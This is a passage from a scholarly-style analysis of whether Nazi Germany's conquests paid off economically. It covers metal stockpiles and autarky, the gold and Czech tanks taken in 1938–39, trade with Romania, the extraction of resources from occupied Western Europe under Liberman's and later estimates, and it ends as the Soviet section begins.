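Germany could not make copper or tin from coal, and it imported most of both from overseas. Just before the war, British intelligence estimated, fairly accurately, that German stocks would cover seven months' use of copper and fourteen months' use of tin. It concluded that Germany could fight under blockade for 15 to 18 months at most. But Germany fought for five and a half years, and at the end of 1944 it had more copper and tin in stock than when the war began.

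Scherner (2022), in *Preparing for the Next Blockade*, argues that German planners had secretly studied the blockade of 1914–1919 and prepared for a longer war than historians usually suppose. He concludes from his statistics that these preparations did more than the unexpected conquests to keep Germany supplied with non-ferrous metals.

Germany prepared partly by using less of some raw materials. Steelmakers replaced part of the nickel in stainless steel with chromium and molybdenum, and Donges cites an estimate that substitution cut nickel consumption across the economy by 22 per cent. Prospectors found more nickel in Lower Silesia, and the government kept the discovery secret and held the nickel in reserve. Hitler disliked stockpiles, but by August 1938 Vereinigte Stahlwerke had secured its manganese supply for more than a year ahead.

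Other substitutions created new dependencies. Aluminium can replace copper in many uses, and Germany increased its aluminium output by 70 per cent between 1936 and 1938. But according to the student journal *Populo Spring 2019* (2019), Germany depended on imports for 99 per cent of its aluminium when the war began.

Recycling was easier to control. Scherner's earlier study, *Die Metallmobilisierung im „Dritten Reich“*, describes how it worked. In July 1936 army historians began a detailed study of how Germany had managed its metals in the First World War. With state help, industry expanded its capacity to process scrap, and researchers worked on better methods of recovering metal. Once the Second World War began, officials collected metal objects that were still in use and had them melted down. They presented one collection, in spring 1940, as the nation's birthday present to Hitler. It brought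 in almost 77,000 tonnes, more than twice what they had expected. Many people seem to have given willingly, but the authorities forced Jews to contribute.

| Share of German consumption met from collected objects | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | January–August 1944 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (per cent) | 7 | 6 | 28 | 30 | 24 | 17 |
| Tin (per cent) | 12 | 10 | 89 | 14 | 13 | 24 |

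The same study shows how close Germany came to needing conquered metal. At first, officials rationed copper and tin so that stocks and new supplies would last at least two years. In January 1940, on Hitler's orders, they decided to use up the stocks, if necessary, to arm for a victory in the west, and they expected both metals to run out in the second half of the year. By early June the campaign was going so well, and they expected to capture so much metal, that they put off melting down the church bells, which they had counted on for about seven months' supply of tin.

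This does not refute Scherner, because the government chose to use its stocks quickly and could have kept rationing them. But it means nobody can observe how long preparation alone would have lasted. The decision also fits the argument of *Desperate Measures* (2020) that economic isolation in wartime pushes leaders towards risky strategies.

Germany's success with metals is a poor guide to its prospects with oil or food. Copper can be recovered after use, so door handles and church bells across Germany were a potential reserve, but fuel and food are used up. *The Economics of the Second World War* summarises the economist Mançur Olson's argument that there are no essential goods, only essential uses, which an economy can usually supply in several ways. Tin fits this description well, but aircraft needed liquid fuel, which Germany had to either make at great expense or get from abroad. Romania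 therefore remained important to Germany, and Hitler looked further east to the Caucasus.

To increase food production, the government offered farmers cheap fertiliser and loans for machinery. According to Evans, Germany was self-sufficient in bread, potatoes, sugar and meat by 1939 but still imported 15 per cent of its food. Fats, eggs and pulses were scarce enough to ration.

### An alternative to expansion, or a preparation for it?

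Autarky could in principle have replaced conquest, because a country that makes its own fuel has less reason to seize an oilfield. The measures did not require an aggressive government, since one that only wanted to survive a blockade might have done much the same. Army officers under the Weimar Republic had proposed developing domestic ore and replacing scarce materials in 1928, drawing on plans from 1916.

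Evans argues that Hitler never saw autarky in this way. In February 1934 Hitler told officers that Germany would need living space in the east in eight years, and that it might have to strike the western powers first. In the 1936 memorandum he called self-sufficiency a temporary measure. In November 1937 he told his senior commanders that autarky "could not be maintained", either in food or in the economy as a whole, and that only force would solve the problem. General Georg Thomas, the army's chief economic planner, described the Four-Year Plan as "military economy at its purest", according to trial records in the Mazal Library. Evans concludes that autarky was a rational temporary measure for a regime that expected to live off conquest.

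The dates support him. Hitler had already said in August 1936, before the Plan began, that autarky would not last, although Evans suggests that food shortages had convinced him of this by late 1937. The Plan's disappointing results therefore cannot have given Hitler the idea of expansion, but they may have affected how soon he wanted it.

There is a good case that preparing for war gave the German government reason to hurry, because each further year of preparation added to the cost. By 1938 Germany was spending more than 20 per cent of its national income on arms, and the government's deficit had reached 9.5 billion Reichsmarks. In 1937 the air force received only a third of the steel it wanted, and aircraft production fell the following year. Conscription and better wages in the towns took workers off the land while the government was trying to grow more food. Evans writes that the regime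 expected the countries it conquered to pay for all this.

But the government could have relieved the pressure by rearming more slowly, as Schacht and Goerdeler had recommended in 1936. That would have freed currency for food and Swedish ore, and left more steel and labour for other uses. The pressure made conquest urgent only because the government had already ruled out slower rearmament. Preparing for war was using up much of what Germany lacked in 1938, so part of any gain from conquest would only replace what the preparations had consumed.

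## Austria, Czechoslovakia and Romania, 1938–1940

Hitler met his commanders in November 1937. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, explain that the service chiefs had asked for the meeting because rearmament was falling behind its targets. They had come to talk about steel, and wanted Hitler to choose between their needs and those of exporters, consumers and the Nazi party's building projects. He first told them that he meant to take Austria and Czechoslovakia, and left armaments for the second half of the meeting.

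Germany took Austria in March 1938, the Sudetenland (the mainly German-speaking Czech border region) in October 1938 and the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, with almost no fighting. These conquests fit the belief in self-reinforcing expansion better than any others of the 1930s.

### The Hossbach memorandum

Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler's military adjutant, recorded Hitler's argument in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937). Hitler again called for farmland in Europe, now stressing that Britain dominated the sea routes for imported food, and asked where Germany could make the "greatest gain at the lowest cost". He expected Austria and Czechoslovakia to supply food for 5 to 6 million people and recruits for about 12 new divisions, one for every million inhabitants. Shorter frontiers would free troops for use elsewhere. With Czechoslovakia defeated,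 Germany would have no enemy on its flank in a war with France, and Poland would be more likely to stay neutral.

The food estimate assumed that Germany could force 2 million people out of Czechoslovakia and 1 million out of Austria. At least half of the expected surplus was therefore food that the expelled people would no longer eat. Austria was a net importer of food, and far fewer than 3 million people left before the war.

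Hitler also said that Germany had to act by 1943–45, because after that its equipment would be ageing and other countries would have caught up in rearmament. He would attack the Czechs sooner if civil war paralysed France, or if France went to war with Italy. The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, objected that France could fight Italy and still outnumber Germany in the west. Blomberg added that the Czech border fortifications now resembled the Maginot Line, France's defences against Germany.

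Historians disagree about how reliable the Hossbach memorandum is as evidence of Hitler's plans. Hossbach wrote it from memory five days after the meeting, and Hitler never checked it. The Nuremberg indictment, in the copy at PHDN (1945), treated the annexations of Austria and Czechoslovakia as preparation for further aggression. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961) that Hitler was mainly trying, for domestic political reasons, to win conservatives over to more arms spending and to isolate Schacht. He pointed out that neither of the conditions for an early attack ever arose. Hugh Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler's intention to fight soon mattered more than his forecast of how the war would begin. Others, including Tim Mason, read the speech as an improvised response to Germany's economic difficulties.

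Taylor's objections count against treating the memorandum as a timetable. They do less to weaken it as evidence of what Hitler expected to gain, since even a speech meant to win support had to offer reasons his commanders would find plausible. But Hossbach recorded nothing about gold, captured weapons or Czech arms factories, which proved more useful than the food. Hitler may well have had them in mind, and Göring certainly wanted Austria's ore and currency, but the memorandum is not evidence that Hitler had planned on these gains.

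### Gold, labour and ore

Within days of the invasion, Germany ordered Austria's central bank liquidated and moved its reserves to Berlin. They included 78 tonnes of gold, according to the OeNB's *The central bank during the Third Reich*. The historian Ralf Banken, writing in a Bundesbank volume on the Reichsbank, puts the total taken from Austria at about 782 million Reichsmark. Göring's officials had estimated 440 million at most. At the price Banken uses for Czech gold, the Austrian gold was worth only about 220 million. The rest was foreign currency, Austria's claims on its trading partners and the foreign assets of private citizens.

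Czechoslovakia yielded less than Austria. Germany obtained 179 million Reichsmark in gold and currency from the Czechoslovak National Bank, and another 45 million through a compulsory levy in the Sudetenland. Together with what Germany took from Austria, this came to about a billion Reichsmark, or just under a fifth of its import bill for 1938.

The money mattered more than that fraction suggests, because Germany paid for most of its imports by barter-like arrangements and was short of currency it could spend anywhere. Roufos (2024), in *The First Cause of Stability of Our Currency is the Concentration Camp*, recounts that the Reichsbank's directors told Hitler in January 1939 that their gold and currency reserves were "no longer available". Banken thinks they exaggerated, since the reserves could still have lasted at least a year. Germany entered the war with more than 800 million Reichsmark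 in reserve, less than it had taken from its two neighbours. Without their money, it would have had to import less or start the war with no reserves. But once the reserves were spent, the regime would need a new source.

Britain was also less accommodating the second time. According to Time's *Foreign News*, the Bank of England handed over Austrian gold in 1938, but in March 1939 Parliament quickly barred British banks from transferring Czech gold and credits. Some Czech gold in London still went to the Reichsbank, because the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel owned by central banks, held it in its own account and obeyed an order from Prague to transfer it. The BIS now acknowledges that Czech officials gave the order under duress. Montagu Norman, the Bank of England's governor, refused to join a French protest, saying it would be dangerous to put political pressure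 on the BIS. Even so, Germany got only 43 of Czechoslovakia's 94 tonnes of gold in 1939.

Austria also had several hundred thousand unemployed workers, many of them skilled, when German employers were short of labour. The Erzberg mine in Styria was producing nearly 2 million tonnes of iron ore a year, equal to about a tenth of Germany's imports. The state-owned Reichswerke soon took control of the mine and began building a steelworks at Linz. But Austria imported most of its coal, which Germany now had to supply.

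### From Czech factories to the Meuse

The most direct way one conquest helped the next was geographical. Once Germany held Austria, it could threaten Czechoslovakia from the south, where the fortifications were thinnest. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could have the Sudetenland, so Germany gained the fortifications Blomberg had worried about without a fight. The rest of the country could then hardly defend itself. Germany occupied it in March 1939, which let German troops attack Poland from the south as well as the west.

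In April 1939 Hitler told the Reichstag, Germany's parliament, that his troops had seized 1,582 aircraft, 2,175 artillery pieces, nearly 44,000 machine guns and more than a million rifles in the Czech lands. He had reason to make the haul sound large. Germany also gained the Škoda works at Pilsen, one of Europe's biggest arms manufacturers, and other modern weapons factories without having to bomb or besiege them.

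The tanks are the easiest part of the haul to trace. Blumberg counts 469 armoured vehicles, including 298 of a model the Germans renamed the Panzer 35(t). The army concentrated these in the 1st Light Division, a motorised formation with fewer tanks than a panzer (armoured) division. The division had 112 of them when it invaded Poland, according to Tank Archives' *A Trophy from Pilsen* (2021). Blumberg reports that only seven of the 218 tanks Germany lost in the campaign were Czech. The army then turned the division into the 6th Panzer Division.

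Czechoslovakia had ordered 150 of a newer model, the Panzer 38(t), in July 1938, but none had entered service when the Germans arrived. The German army took over the order and had the Prague manufacturer, ČKD, continue production. By the spring of 1940 the army had received more than 200, according to Panzermaenner's *Panzer 38(t) of 7. Panzer-Division in France 1940* (2019). The 38(t) became the main tank of the 7th and 8th Panzer Divisions, which had also begun as light divisions.

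In *Causes of War*, Van Evera cites the historian P. M. H. Bell for the claim that Czech vehicles equipped three of the ten panzer divisions that attacked France. Figures for May 1940 published by Chris Intel Corner (2013) support this, although about half of the tanks in the three divisions were not Czech types.

| Division | Czech tanks | Panzer I and II (light) | Panzer III | Panzer IV | Command tanks | Total |
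|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 118 | 60 | 0 | 31 | 14 | 223 |
| 7th | 91 | 102 | 0 | 24 | 8 | 225 |
| 8th | 116 | 58 | 0 | 23 | 15 | 212 |
| Other seven divisions together | 0 | 1,254 | 349 | 202 | 117 | 1,922 |

Czech tanks made up only 13 per cent of the total, but they were more important than that share suggests because they had a 37 mm gun, like most Panzer IIIs. The Panzer I carried only machine guns and the Panzer II a 20 mm gun. Czech tanks accounted for nearly half of the German tanks with 37 mm guns. The three divisions that used them had no Panzer IIIs. If Germany had spread its Panzer IIIs across all ten divisions, each would have had about 35, instead of the average of about 50 in the other seven.

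All three divisions took part in the advance through the Ardennes that split the Allied armies. Erwin Rommel's 7th Panzer Division broke out across the river Meuse on 14 May and defeated a French armoured division at Flavion the next day.

Czech tanks therefore did help Germany reach the Meuse, though they were not enough to decide the campaign. France had more than 3,200 tanks on its north-eastern front alone, and Germany won largely because it concentrated its armour where the French did not expect it. About two thirds of the Czech tanks in these divisions were 38(t)s, most of which workers in Prague had built under German rule. The working factory was thus worth more to Germany than the captured tanks. The transfer discount was small here because the plant was intact and its staff kept working.

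The advantage did not last long. According to Blumberg's figures, Czech models made up 23 per cent of German tank strength when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but their guns and armour were no match for the newest Soviet tanks. By the end of November, no Panzer 35(t) was fit for action. Czech factories later used the 38(t) chassis for self-propelled guns.

### Romania: trade and oil without annexation

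Germany drew on the resources of Romania, Europe's largest oil producer outside the Soviet Union, without annexing it. It relied mainly on clearing agreements, under which two countries settled their trade without using foreign currency. A German firm that bought Romanian maize paid marks into an account in Berlin. Romania's central bank paid the exporter in lei, and Romanian importers used the marks in Berlin to buy German goods. If Germany bought more than it sold, Romania was left with marks it could spend only in Germany, which amounted to an interest-free loan to Germany. By the end of 1934 Germany owed its clearing partners 322 million Reichsmark, and Banken notes that these partners would hardly let the debt grow further.

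South-eastern Europe supplied 22 per cent of German imports in 1938, up from 7.5 per cent in 1928, according to Evans. Part of the rise was due to the Depression. The total value of German imports had fallen by more than half, so Germany spent a similar sum on the region's goods in both years, although lower prices meant that the money bought more in 1938.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman, who had left Germany in 1933, explained why such trade gave Germany political power. He distinguished the supply effect, in which a country's imports make it stronger in war, from the influence effect, in which it gains a hold over its partner because it can threaten to stop trading. This hold is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to sell or buy elsewhere.

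This dependence is one-sided when one partner is much larger than the other. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of German imports, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. Hirschman measured how far a country's trade depended on a few partners by squaring each partner's percentage share, adding the squares and taking the square root. A country that traded with only one partner would score 100, and one that traded equally with four would score 50.

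Hirschman's theory also explains why Germany might pay more than the world price, as it often did for Balkan crops. Good terms gave farmers and exporters in the partner country a reason to oppose a break with Germany. The historian Alan Milward later disputed that Germany had exploited these countries, pointing to the favourable terms they obtained. Both arguments can be right, because the more these countries gained from the trade, the more they stood to lose if Germany ended it.

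Buying Romania's oil gave Germany less influence than buying its maize, because Romania could sell oil to anyone and preferred buyers who paid in hard currency. Germany made up for some of this through its control of arms supplies. The Romanian army used Czech weapons and had large orders with Czech factories, so from March 1939 Germany could decide whether those orders were delivered. On 23 March, eight days after German troops entered Prague, Romania signed a treaty that promised Germany a share in developing Romanian farms, mines and oilfields in return for arms and equipment.

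Even then Romania did not give in completely. In December 1939 it agreed to deliver 130,000 tonnes of oil a month to Germany, but deliveries fell far short that winter, when the Danube froze and Britain and France were buying Romanian oil partly to keep it from Germany. In late May 1940, as the Allied armies in France were collapsing, Romania signed a pact exchanging oil for arms, some of them from the defeated Polish army, on terms that protected Germany from the wartime rise in oil prices. Germany received a little over a million tonnes of Romanian oil in 1940, about as much as Germany itself had produced in 1938, and close to 3 million in 1941.

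Each German victory thus improved Germany's terms with Romania. Germany got the oil without governing the country or running its wells, although it kept troops there from October 1940 to protect the oilfields. But this was not simply peaceful trade, because France's defeat had left Romania with little choice of customers.

### The guarantees and the closing window

The occupation of Prague changed British policy more than either of the earlier annexations had. Hitler could present those as uniting Germans in one state, but most of the people he now ruled in Bohemia and Moravia were Czech. Two days after the occupation, Romania's minister in London, Virgil Tilea, reported that Germany was demanding control of Romania's economy. His government denied it, but the report alarmed British ministers, who feared that Romanian oil would help Germany withstand a blockade. Britain and France promised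 on 31 March to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence, and on 13 April they gave similar guarantees to Romania and Greece. Britain also doubled its part-time Territorial Army and introduced its first peacetime conscription.

Rearmament had begun before the annexations, so only part of it counts as a drawback of them for Germany. British defence spending was already rising when Germany took Austria, but it went up from roughly 250 million pounds in 1937 to 400 million in 1938. British factories built about 2,800 aircraft in 1938 and 7,900 in 1939, while German output rose from 5,200 to 8,300. France bought American fighters and raised its arms spending sharply after Munich.

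Van Evera, in *Origins of the Second World War*, describes Germany's military advantage in 1938–40 as large but temporary. Germany had spent a far larger share of its income on arms than Britain or France, which were now catching up. He regards a temporary advantage as an incentive to attack while it lasts. Hitler reasoned the same way on 22 August 1939, when he told his generals that Germany's economy could hold out for only a few more years and that favourable political conditions would be gone in two or three. In 1937 he had thought Germany could wait until 1943–45. The annexations had helped bring the deadline forward by provoking some of the rearmament he now wanted to forestall.

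The British and French guarantees to Poland did not deter Hitler. Van Evera notes that Germany's bloodless gains had damaged both sides' credibility. Hitler doubted that governments which had given way at Munich would fight for Poland, and they no longer trusted his promises. His pact with the Soviet Union in late August 1939 gave him another reason to think they would hold back. Britain and France declared war on 3 September but did little to help the Poles.

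On land, the Allies had lost more at Munich than they gained in the spring of 1939. Czechoslovakia had mobilised over a million men behind strong fortifications in September 1938. Poland was already an ally of France, and Britain had only ten fully trained divisions in France by May 1940. The rival in the invented example simply gained a willing ally, but the real coalition first lost one and was slow to replace it. Up to June 1940, Germany clearly gained more from the three annexations than it lost through the reaction to them.

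In 1940, however, British factories built about 15,000 aircraft, while German factories built just over 10,000. David Edgerton, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, attributes Britain's rapid mobilisation to its wealth, its command of the sea and its ability to import heavily while exporting very little. Britain and France could use those advantages only if they had time. If the French had held the Meuse in May 1940, Germany would have faced two empires that could buy supplies overseas, while the gold it had taken from Austria and Czechoslovakia ran down and Romania remained free to sell its oil to either side.

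## Occupied Western Europe, 1940–1944

Between April and June 1940 Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. The combined output of occupied Western Europe in 1938 was 86 per cent of Germany's, according to figures from the economic historian Hein Klemann in Broadberry and Harrison's collection. Austria and the Czech lands had brought Germany gold, workers and tank factories, but on a much smaller scale. Germany's extraction from the west over the next four years is the strongest evidence that conquering industrial regions can be profitable.

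### Paying with the victim's own money

German soldiers and officials began by taking goods outright. Eugene White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* cites an estimate that they looted goods worth 154 billion francs from France, at 1938 prices, about a third of it military equipment. But an occupier can take a stock of copper only once, and the factories that need it then stop working. To get new goods every year, Germany had to keep the factories open, which it did mainly by buying what they made.

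Germany bought goods in the occupied countries with money that those countries supplied. A French finance inspector, quoted in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006), wrote that the Germans always paid properly, "but they paid with the money that they stole from us". *Paying for Hitler's War* (Scherner and White) explains that Germany usually made each country's central bank open an account for the occupation authorities. If the German army wanted lorries from a French manufacturer, it drew on its account at the Banque de France. The manufacturer received the full price in francs, and the bank recorded the sum as a debt of the French government. The government then had to raise taxes, sell bonds or let the extra money push up prices, so French taxpayers, savers and consumers bore the cost.

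At the armistice, Germany set France's payments at 400 million francs a day. Officially this covered the cost of the occupying army, but a year of payments would have equalled about a third of France's 1939 output. According to the French negotiators, Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, said the money would let the Germans "buy the whole of France". At first the Germans could not spend it all, and in May 1941 they cut the rate to 300 million. In December 1942, with the war in the Soviet Union going badly, they raised it to 500 million.

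| Year | French payments (billion francs) | Share of that year's French output (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9 |

The shares in this table, which come from White, are probably too high because official output figures leave out a black market that may have been worth 15 to 20 per cent of the economy.

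Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark. Occhino and colleagues cite estimates that this overvalued the mark by 50 to 63 per cent, so a mark bought at least 50 per cent more in France than it would have at earlier rates. Rising French prices eroded this advantage. At the official inflation rate of 17 to 24 per cent a year, it would have disappeared within two or three years if German prices had stayed the same.

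France and Germany traded through a clearing account like those Germany had used in the Balkans, and by the end of 1943 Germany owed France almost 119 billion francs.

### Why officials and firms cooperated

Germany left France with a government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based at Vichy. The Vichy government set economic policy for most of the country, although it needed German approval to apply its laws in the occupied zone. According to White, Pétain and his chief ministers expected Britain to surrender, leaving Germany in control of Europe. They hoped that cooperation would earn France a tolerable position afterwards, and feared that direct German rule would be worse. The governor of the Banque de France, Yves Bréart de Boisanger, later said that on purely financial grounds he would soon have demanded an end to the payments, but that he had not done so because he thought France and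 Germany had to be reconciled.

French officials also remembered the inflation of the 1920s. They froze wages, controlled prices, rationed goods and pressed banks to buy government bonds, so that much of the money paid to Germany's suppliers returned to the treasury. Taxes covered 30 per cent of the payments to Germany, bonds 36 per cent and newly created money 34 per cent. Both of Vichy's finance ministers rejected faster inflation, which would have reduced what Germany could buy with its francs.

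Firms had a simpler reason to cooperate. A company that accepted a German order was paid, while the whole country bore the loss, which one company could do little to reduce by refusing. Many factories had been short of orders since the Depression. Klemann finds that Western Europe's economies boomed from late 1940 until the autumn of 1941 and reached full employment for the first time since 1929. Profits and investment rose. Scherner and White report that after the war, people in Denmark hushed up the good wartime profits because these did not fit the accepted story of general suffering.

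All this made the occupation cheap. Germany needed few troops to control France because French officials collected the taxes and French police kept order.

### Workers for German factories

As the army took more men, Germany's own civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944. Foreigners made up much of the difference. By 1944, according to White, 7.9 million of them were working in Germany, a fifth of its labour force. Poland and the Soviet Union supplied many more workers than France did, but more of the French were skilled.

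In September 1941 Germany held about 950,000 French prisoners of war, whom it used as labour. In summer 1942 Vichy agreed to find 150,000 civilian workers in return for the release of 50,000 prisoners. Too few people volunteered, so Vichy introduced compulsion in September, and in February 1943 it called up men born between 1920 and 1922 for two years' labour service. By autumn 1943 almost 1.4 million French prisoners and civilian workers were in Germany. Occhino and colleagues estimate that France lost about a tenth of its labour force this way.

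German officials disagreed about whether to bring foreign workers to Germany. Fritz Sauckel, who ran the labour draft, believed that they would produce more there. Speer, the armaments minister, wanted to use them in factories in their own countries and obtained exemptions from the draft for workers at selected French plants. Klemann's evidence supports Speer's view. For every worker the Germans took from Western Europe, two others went into hiding, so a local economy could lose three workers for each one Germany gained. Some of those who fled the draft joined the resistance.

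### Liberman's estimate

The test set out earlier compares a conqueror's rate of extraction abroad with its rate of mobilization at home. Liberman's study of the German occupations provides the figures. As Van Evera reports them, Germany's extraction, net of occupation costs, averaged 33 per cent of prewar national product a year in the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Norway, Denmark and the Czech lands. The rate was 44 per cent in the Netherlands and Belgium and 19 per cent in Denmark. These figures cover the period from each country's surrender to March 1944. In 1940–43 Germany mobilized an average of 52 per cent of its own prewar product for war.

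Dividing 33 by 52 gives about 63 per cent, so each unit of conquered economy was worth about 37 per cent less than a unit of the German economy (the transfer discount). The same calculation gives a discount of 15 per cent for the Netherlands and Belgium and 63 per cent for Denmark.

The gain was large even after this discount. The Western European economies were together 86 per cent as big as Germany's, so a third of their output would equal about 28 per cent of Germany's prewar product. That would have added more than half to what Germany mobilized at home. If Liberman's figures are even roughly right, a conqueror could still gain from occupying an advanced society despite modern nationalism.

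The calculation assumes that Germany is a fair standard of comparison. Strictly, the comparison should be with the original owners, but nobody knows how much an undefeated France would have mobilized by 1943. Britain mobilized 50 per cent of its prewar product in its first four full years of war, and the United States mobilized 67 per cent in its first two. At those rates, the discount would be 34 or 51 per cent respectively.

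Some of what net extraction leaves out makes conquest look less profitable than it was. Van Evera describes net extraction as the value of the material taken, less occupation costs. That definition counts a lathe sent from Lille to Essen as a gain, but it treats the shells that a conscripted worker from Lille made in Essen as German output rather than as a gain from conquest.

Other omissions make the gains from conquest look larger. The calculation leaves out the cost of the 1940 campaign and stops before the Allied invasion of France in June 1944. It also counts everything Germany obtained as a gain from conquest, although Germany could get some industrial goods without conquering the supplier. Sweden sold Germany iron ore, ball bearings and machine tools, and Switzerland sold it machinery. Both countries did so partly to avoid an invasion, so this was hardly ordinary trade, but Germany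 did not have to occupy them.

### Later estimates

Newer work on France gives a slightly lower rate of extraction. In constant prices, White puts the total payments at 111 per cent of France's 1939 output, or 147 per cent with the loot. Spread over the four years and two months between the armistice and the liberation of Paris, that is about 27 per cent a year, or 35 per cent with the loot. Against Germany's 52 per cent, the discount would be 48 per cent without the loot and 32 per cent with it.

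Both figures probably overstate what Germany gained from the occupation. They include what Germany spent on its garrison, which Liberman subtracts, and they rely on official prices that understated inflation, so they overstate the real value of the later payments. The annual shares in the table above are even less comparable with Liberman's 33 per cent, because they measure gross payments as a share of a shrinking economy.

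Klemann estimates that all of occupied Europe contributed 118 billion Reichsmark, or 28.6 per cent, of Germany's total war costs, including booty and forced labour. Western Europe's payments alone came to 75.6 billion, or about 18 per cent. Even if all the booty and forced labour had come from the west, which it did not, the western share would have been only 24 per cent. Klemann reckons that the western countries would have supplied around 40 per cent if Germany had exploited them as intensively as its own economy.

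These percentages suggest a discount of at least 40 per cent, and perhaps more than half. They make the occupation look slightly less productive than it was, since Germany's war costs include months when it did not yet hold the west or had already lost it. Klemann nevertheless calls the exploitation a relative failure, above all in France. The French contributed 955 Reichsmark a head, the Dutch 1,667 and the Norwegians 2,379. Had France paid at the Dutch rate, occupied Europe's share of the war's cost would have risen to 36 per cent.

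Scherner and White put more weight on how much Germany received. They estimate that money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of its war costs, which is consistent with Klemann's total. They also draw on Scherner's research into weapons contracts, which shows that occupied Europe delivered far more arms, and for longer, than earlier historians had thought. Countries under German occupation or influence paid for or produced about a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and materials, a contribution that standard histories of the German war economy had largely ignored.

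The newer research therefore suggests that the occupied countries were more important to the German war economy than older histories indicated, but that the discount was somewhat higher than Liberman's figures imply. A discount of between two fifths and a half seems reasonable, though the estimates measure different things and no single figure is very reliable.

Scherner and White also cite a study which found that a considerable share of France's "occupation costs" went to the war on the Eastern Front. This is direct evidence for the belief that conquest is self-reinforcing, since Germany used what it took from one conquered country to attack another country, although that attack failed.

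### Coal, food and falling output

The western boom ended when coal and raw materials ran short. France had imported nearly all its oil and much of its coal, some of it from Britain, and Dutch and Danish farmers had fed their animals partly on grain and oilseed from overseas. Once Germany occupied these countries, the British blockade applied to them too. Germany had gained factories and farms that could not run at full capacity without supplies it lacked.

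When Germany occupied the Netherlands and Denmark, it also lost the neutral trade that had helped it get round the blockade in the First World War. The loss may not have been large, since Britain had learned by 1916 how to limit such trade, but it still offset some of what Germany gained from conquest.

German coal could have kept more French factories running. Klemann argues that Nazi leaders did not see the advantage of sending fuel and materials abroad when Germany was short of them, so Germany received less from France. The more fanatical Nazis, disappointed by French deliveries, demanded more workers, which reduced French production further.

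French output was 25 per cent lower by 1943 and 47 per cent lower by 1944, according to official figures that again leave out the black market. In the Netherlands, legal economic activity fell by about a quarter, but Klemann estimates that total activity fell by only 14 per cent once secret production is included. Dutch farmers may have kept 20 to 25 per cent of their production out of the official count. This hidden economy helped many people survive, and Germany had trouble controlling it.

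Those who could not afford black-market food suffered most. White reports that the average French adult consumed 2,500 calories a day in 1939, while official rations at their lowest provided 1,200. Mortality rose, and the Netherlands had a famine in 1944. Klemann counts 871,000 deaths in France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway during the war, or 1.3 per cent of their population. The dead included 214,000 Jews, whom the Germans murdered with the help of French police and other collaborators, and 421,000 other civilians. Liberman's measure excludes these deaths because it covers only what the conqueror gained and spent.

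### Are modern societies easier to exploit?

Liberman argues that a developed economy makes it easier for a ruthless occupier to compel obedience. An advanced country already has tax offices, a central bank, railways and ration cards, and its people depend on them for wages and food. An occupier who controls these institutions needs fewer soldiers to enforce obedience. Van Evera adds that cities are easier to police than the countryside.

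The western occupations mostly support this. Klemann does not think sabotage explains France's disappointing deliveries, and according to Occhino and colleagues, Liberman attributes the fall in output to a shortage of raw materials rather than resistance. Western Europe contributed 1,170 Reichsmark per person, compared with 90 in the east, which was much poorer and more heavily fought over.

The two regions differed in more than development. There was little fighting in the west between June 1940 and June 1944, and Nazi racial policy was less brutal towards most of its population. The Czech lands help separate these influences, because the Nazis regarded Czechs as racially inferior but wanted their factories. Germany gave the Czechs larger official rations than anyone else in occupied Europe, and few non-Jewish civilians died there. Klemann concludes that racism mattered less than productivity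 and distance from the fighting, which supports Liberman's view that an occupier has a reason to keep a developed society working.

Ruthlessness had less consistent results. French payments peaked in 1943, when German demands were harshest, but so did the number of French workers in Germany, and the labor draft drove others into hiding. The French had also cooperated partly because they expected Germany to win, which became harder to believe after its defeat at Stalingrad early that year. An occupier that relies on local officials can therefore lose some of their help just when it needs more of it.

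It is also doubtful that Germany could have kept up these rates for much longer than four years. Loot accounted for about a quarter of what it took from France, and it could not loot the same goods again. Much of the rest came from borrowing, and France's public debt rose from 98 per cent of annual output in 1939 to 216 per cent in 1944. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) estimates that bringing the debt back to a sustainable level over twenty years, without inflation, would have cost nearly a fifth of French consumption every year, and it treats its estimates of the burden as lower bounds. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Occhino, Oosterlinck and White think the payments were probably the most an occupier could extract while leaving a state intact.

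But wartime conditions also limited how much Germany could extract. A victorious Germany could have reopened the sea routes and supplied French industry with coal and oil. It would also have had time to organise the occupation better. Klemann notes that the war began about five years earlier than Göring had expected, so German authorities improvised their methods and often worked against one another. Occupation did not always reduce a country's industrial capacity, and the Netherlands had substantially more in 1945 than in 1940.

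Four years of occupation cannot show which of these influences would have been stronger in peacetime. Germany's more pressing problem in 1941 was that the occupied west could not supply the oil and grain Germany lacked. Hitler expected to get them from the Soviet Union.

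## Soviet grain and oil, 1939–1943

When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, it was buying Soviet grain, oil and manganese. Soviet deliveries kept crossing the border by train until the last hours before the attack. Hitler gave up this trade because he expected to get much more by taking the land, and because he did not want Germany's food and fuel to depend on Stalin. Since Germany first bought from the Soviet Union and then occupied much of it, the results of trade and conquest can be compared directly.

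### A disputed remark about Ukraine

The best-known statement of Hitler's motive comes from Carl Burckhardt, the Swiss diplomat who represented the League of Nations in Danzig and visited Hitler in the Alps on 11 August 1939. In memoirs published in 1960, Burckhardt recalled Hitler saying that everything he did was aimed at Russia, and that if the West was too blind to see this, he would come to terms with Stalin, defeat the West and then turn on the Soviet Union. Hitler supposedly added that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again, as in the last war.

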